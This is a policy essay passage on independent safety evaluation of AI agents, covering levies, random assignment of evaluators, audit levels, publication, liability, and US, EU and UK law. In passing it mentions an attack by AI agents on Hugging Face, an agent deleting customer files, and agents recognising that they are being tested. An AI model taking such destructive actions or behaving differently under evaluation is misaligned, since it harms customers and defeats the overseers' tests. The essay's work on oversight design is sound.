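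Under a levy, every developer pays into a fund, and the fund pays each evaluator the same fee whatever it finds. This breaks the link between a company's money and the report on that company, as central payment did in Gujarat. The levy has to be compulsory, or the developers that expect bad results will leave. Illinois offers a small precedent, since the state agency that administers its AI safety law can divide its costs among the large developers, although that money will not pay for the audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

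The fund would also have to pay for computing. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Nothing suggests that the credits made the report more favorable to OpenAI, but an investigator who relies on the company for computing can continue only as long as the company is willing to supply it.

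### Who picks the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator may pick the one that understands its systems best, or the one most likely to pass it. A government can limit the choice to an approved list, which keeps out frauds and amateurs. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further, building on their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators in each field, and each AI company would buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete for clients, but they could not do so by accepting worse outcomes.

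A market of private regulators depends on the government noticing when one of them fails. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need the expertise to judge outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic. One of their examples is road safety, where a government can count crashes. Nobody keeps a similar count of harmful actions by AI agents, and most companies would rather not report theirs, so a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years.

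Random assignment is the most direct way to prevent evaluator shopping. But evaluators specialise, so a simple draw could send an expert on deception to test for break-ins. The fund could draw only from evaluators qualified for the test. It could also let the developer reject one evaluator for a stated reason, for example because the evaluator also advises a rival.

A public register would be a cheaper safeguard. As a condition of approval, evaluators would have to list each evaluation before starting it. A buyer could then ask about every evaluation a vendor had commissioned, not only the one it advertised.

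### What the evaluator may see

An evaluator can buy a publicly available agent under another name, as Artificial Analysis does with models, so that the vendor cannot prepare a special version. This would give the bank good evidence because the evaluator would test the same product the bank would get. It would not reveal incidents that only the vendor knows about, and it would do little to show whether the agent had recognised the test.

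Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and note that their cost estimates are loose. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, largely accepting what the company tells them | Undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
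| 2 | Several months, relying mainly on direct evidence and checking that the system tested is the one in use | Long-running concealment, faults in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with access to information about all the company's activities | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Monitoring strong enough to catch a company determined to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

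The paper considers level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. It recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and that the leading companies reach level 2 soon.

A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it from an evaluator it dislikes. For Redwood Research, losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", according to a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. METR and Apollo would probably lose more. A legal right of access would remove the threat. Auditors in Illinois will have one, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Without such a right, evaluators can follow Brundage and colleagues' advice and count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

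### Who controls publication

If the developer controls publication of an evaluation, it can protect its secrets, but its failures may never become public. Buyers learn more when the evaluator controls publication, but developers will be reluctant to show the evaluator anything sensitive. Most proposals let the developer redact certain things and differ on who supervises the redactions.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The developer decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore be in the same position as the British committee that Anthropic refused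 in December.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company would publish a summary, the auditor would confirm that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. This seems clearly better than Illinois's rule, because someone with no stake in the outcome would see what the company had removed.

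The evaluator could publish results for ordinary products without the developer's permission, since a test of a coding agent on general sale need not contain any secrets. The developer would get a week to correct factual errors. Buyers would need to know the exact version tested, the number of runs, the number of harmful actions, and who paid for the test.

### Who checks the evaluators

California's laws mostly rely on complaints. SB 813 requires the state to write procedures for suspending approved testers over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor records. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and lets people report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Complaints will catch auditors who offend somebody, but vendors will not complain about generous reports.

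Brundage and colleagues want a body, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If a fund paid for 30 evaluations a year and repeated six at random, about the rate in Gujarat, an evaluator that did five of the 30 carelessly would have a 70 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated. If six evaluators did five each, the fund could make that certain by repeating one from each, chosen at random.

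A rerun may give a different result by chance, so the back-checker should also read the recorded runs from the original evaluation. Chance would not explain, for example, why a report left out a recorded run in which the agent deleted a customer's files.

*Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, recommends that governments reward private regulators steadily and withhold the reward from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each fault they find works worse, because AI companies adapt to how hard the regulators are looking, which gives regulators less reason to improve their methods.

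### Who is liable for a wrong result

Few evaluators would take the work if they had to pay for every harm they failed to predict. For example, a $250,000 evaluation with a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million claim has an expected cost of $500,000, twice the fee. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to decline the riskiest systems, where testing is most useful. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. An evaluator that hid a fault would still be liable.

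Certification can also affect a developer's liability. An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its product when the injury happened, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Such a presumption gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certificate far more valuable and so increases the temptation to shop for one. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, which is safer while nobody knows how reliable the certificates will be.

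Without legal protection, an honest audit can hurt the company that commissions it. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that the findings may become evidence in lawsuits and investigations, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege. Some developers may therefore ask auditors to put as little as possible in writing. A rule setting the minimum contents of a report would make this harder.

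### When a result expires

A fixed period, as in Illinois and under AIUC-1, is easiest to administer, but it isn't tied to changes in the product. If a vendor changes its agent's model every eight weeks and an evaluation takes 11 weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic did, the report will already be out of date when it is published.

Brundage and colleagues would tie each conclusion to stated conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdraw it when those conditions change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should invalidate a conclusion. If every small update did, vendors might delay security fixes to keep their certificates, but if small updates never did, they could add up until the certificate was attached to an entirely different agent.

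A short automated retest could handle most updates. If an agent completed 3,000 fresh test tasks without a destructive action, its rate of such actions would probably be below one in 1,000, and the evaluator could extend the earlier result. A new underlying model would require a full evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has criteria for when one model is "similarly safe" to another, which could be a starting point.

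### How the proposals compare

| | Approved verification organisations (SB 813) | Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Certification tied to insurance (AIUC-1) | Government testing (AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer, at market rates | Developer | Often the developer now; later perhaps insurers or a levy | Vendor | Taxpayers |
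| Who picks the evaluator | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, under standard terms meant to prevent shopping | Vendor | No choice; the institute does the tests |
| Access | By contract | Depends on the licence | Deeper at each level | The vendor's controls and product | Whatever developers agree to |
| Publication | No duty to publish an audit | Depends on the licence | Summary that the auditor confirms is fair | Vendor need not show a failure | Terms not public |
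| Check on evaluators | State can withdraw approval | Government judges outcomes and can revoke licences | Oversight body, which could have audits repeated | Insurer may have to pay for failures | None made public |
| Liability | Audit is evidence, not a defence | Up to each government | Protection for honest auditors | Insurer covers some losses | No special rule |
| Expiry | None in the law | Depends on the licence | When the stated conditions change | One year, with tests every three months | Each result covers one version |

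None of the five assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a common fund, two of the changes that the Gujarat researchers made together. Government testing comes closest, since no developer chooses or pays the institute.

The bank could get most of what it needs from a modest scheme. A levy would pay into a fund for testing agents on general sale. The fund would assign evaluators at random, have a fifth of their work repeated and publish everything. Deep access matters more for the dangers that worry governments, such as a model that helps build a weapon.

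### What the law requires so far

The new American laws mostly deal with those larger dangers. The Illinois audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so an agent that wiped a bank's test database would fall far below the threshold.

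The auditors will also check mainly whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer that promised little could do well. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A first fine for skipping the audit could therefore be no more than the price of a level 2 audit, although bad publicity would probably cost a large developer much more.

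California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo audits. California's new laws regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. From 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 7 December that another California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in large developers and extend the state's rules to more companies.

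Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for such organisations.

A bipartisan congressional draft published in June, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license verification organisations to oversee the most advanced models, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The organisations would report dangerous systems to the US attorney general. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which could stop the Illinois audits from starting on time. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which takes its audits and transparency reports from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia's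 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice accept independent external evaluation, at least if they can find a qualified assessor. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its members to use grants and competitions to create a market of assessors.

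Britain still relies on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the wider checking of AI systems in the country as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined whether it should become a profession.

### Objections

The field may have too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR's study of Anthropic took about six and a half person-months. At that rate, 36 evaluations a year would need about 20 full-time staff, and repeating them every quarter would need nearly 80, a large share of the field. Automating tests and training academics to do part of the work would help. Given the shortage, it makes sense to begin with products and light tests rather than wait.

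The industry could capture the body that approves evaluators, because people move easily between developers, evaluators and governments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) advises California on how to verify developers' safety claims. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how small the field is, though they aren't evidence that the advice was biased.

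Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Restoring the longer ban would help, though it would make auditing less attractive to people who have few other potential employers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that most of the oversight body's protection should come from its structure, with varied funding and many board members from outside both industries.

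Small developers might not be able to afford evaluation. Illinois exempts them for this reason, but that doesn't help a bank that wants to buy from a start-up. A levy scaled to revenue would fund their evaluations while charging them little.

Evaluators could also leak secrets. Companies already show sensitive material to accountants and possible buyers, and evaluators can use the same safeguards, such as working on the company's premises or each seeing only part of the material. Technical safeguards are less mature. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides run an evaluation without revealing the rest of their data, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

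The most serious objection is that a weak test could reassure people more than it should. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says making evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is still "notoriously difficult". The label "third-party tested" is also vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some outside assessors mainly add expertise or capacity to a developer's own testing, which is useful but doesn't verify the developer's claims.

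California will have to state on its website that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any AI system. Gartner prints a similar notice, but buyers still treat a Leader in its Magic Quadrant as the best product. Evaluators would do better to drop the word "pass" and publish a rate with its uncertainty, such as "no destructive actions in 3,000 tasks, so probably fewer than one in 1,000". That rate could still mislead if agents recognise that they are being tested, and the evaluation report should say so beside the figure.

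### A budget for 30 developers

Suppose a fund evaluates 30 developers once a year and repeats six of the evaluations. If each costs $250,000, the total is

(30 + 6) × $250,000 = $9 million,

or $300,000 per developer on average. The back-checks account for $50,000 of that.

Suppose three of the developers have $20 billion in annual revenue, seven have $1 billion and 20 have $25 million. Their combined revenue is $67.5 billion, so a levy of about 0.013 per cent would raise $9 million.

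| Developers | Revenue each | Flat fee | Flat fee as share of revenue | Fee scaled to revenue | Scaled fee with a $25,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 large | $20 billion | $300,000 | 0.0015% | $2,667,000 | $2,537,000 |
| 7 medium | $1 billion | $300,000 | 0.03% | $133,000 | $127,000 |
| 20 small | $25 million | $300,000 | 1.2% | $3,300 | $25,000 |

The flat fee would be a serious burden for a small developer and negligible for a large one. Under the scaled fee, the three largest developers would pay 89 per cent of the total. If the scheme were voluntary and one of them left, the fund would lose about 30 per cent of its income, so its managers would be almost as afraid of offending a big developer as evaluators are now. This is the main reason to make the levy compulsory.

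The $9 million budget is probably too low for anything beyond a product test, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a level 1 audit costs $300,000 or more. At $1 million per evaluation, the total would be $36 million. A flat fee would then equal 4.8 per cent of a small developer's revenue, while the scaled fee would be about $13,300 for a small developer and $10.7 million for a large one. Four short retests a year for each developer, at $50,000 per retest, would add $6 million to the original $9 million.

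Revenue is an imperfect basis for setting fees. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it would argue for counting only its AI revenue, which is harder to audit. If fees depended only on revenue, the developer of a free, open-source agent with no revenue would pay nothing, but the fund could still test the agent.

### What analyst firms could do now

Analyst firms could improve their rankings without waiting for a levy or a law. Gartner already requires coding agents to have approval steps and detailed logs. Without running any tests itself, it could also require each vendor to publish the results of safety tests on the finished agent, including the version tested, the number of runs, the number of harmful actions and who did the testing.

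Few developers in the AI Agent Index publish results of their own safety tests. At that rate, only two of Gartner's 12 vendors would qualify if the rule applied immediately. Gartner could announce the rule a year before applying it and, until then, print "no published safety evidence" beside the names of vendors that have none. Few vendors would want to keep that label, and a small vendor could remove it by publishing the results of a modest test.

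Safety evidence should appear separately from the commercial scores. If safety made up 10 per cent of the total, a vendor that fell from 5 to 1 on safety would lose only 0.4 points, which it could recover by scoring one point higher on criteria worth 40 per cent. Forrester and IDC already use the vendor markers on their charts to show extra information, and a marker could also show whether anyone outside the company had tested the agent.

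Each piece of evidence would need a date and a model version, so that a buyer could see, for example, that the tests took place in April on a model the vendor has since replaced. Gartner could update this information every few weeks, even if it changed vendors' rankings only once or twice a year.

The firms could also disclose how much they earn from each vendor they rank, which would be more informative than only identifying which vendors are clients. Gartner could place each vendor in a revenue band, such as under $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, or over $1 million, and report revenue from reprints separately from revenue from advice. Bands would keep contract details private while letting outsiders test whether vendors that pay more rank higher.

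Vendors, particularly those with weak safety results, would probably resist requests for safety evidence, and an analyst firm would worry about losing their business to a competitor that asked for less. But buyers supply most of Gartner's income, and it might start collecting safety evidence if a few large banks asked for it on their next analyst calls. Forrester could more easily go first, since it already shows clients its scores and weights and would only have to add a column for safety.
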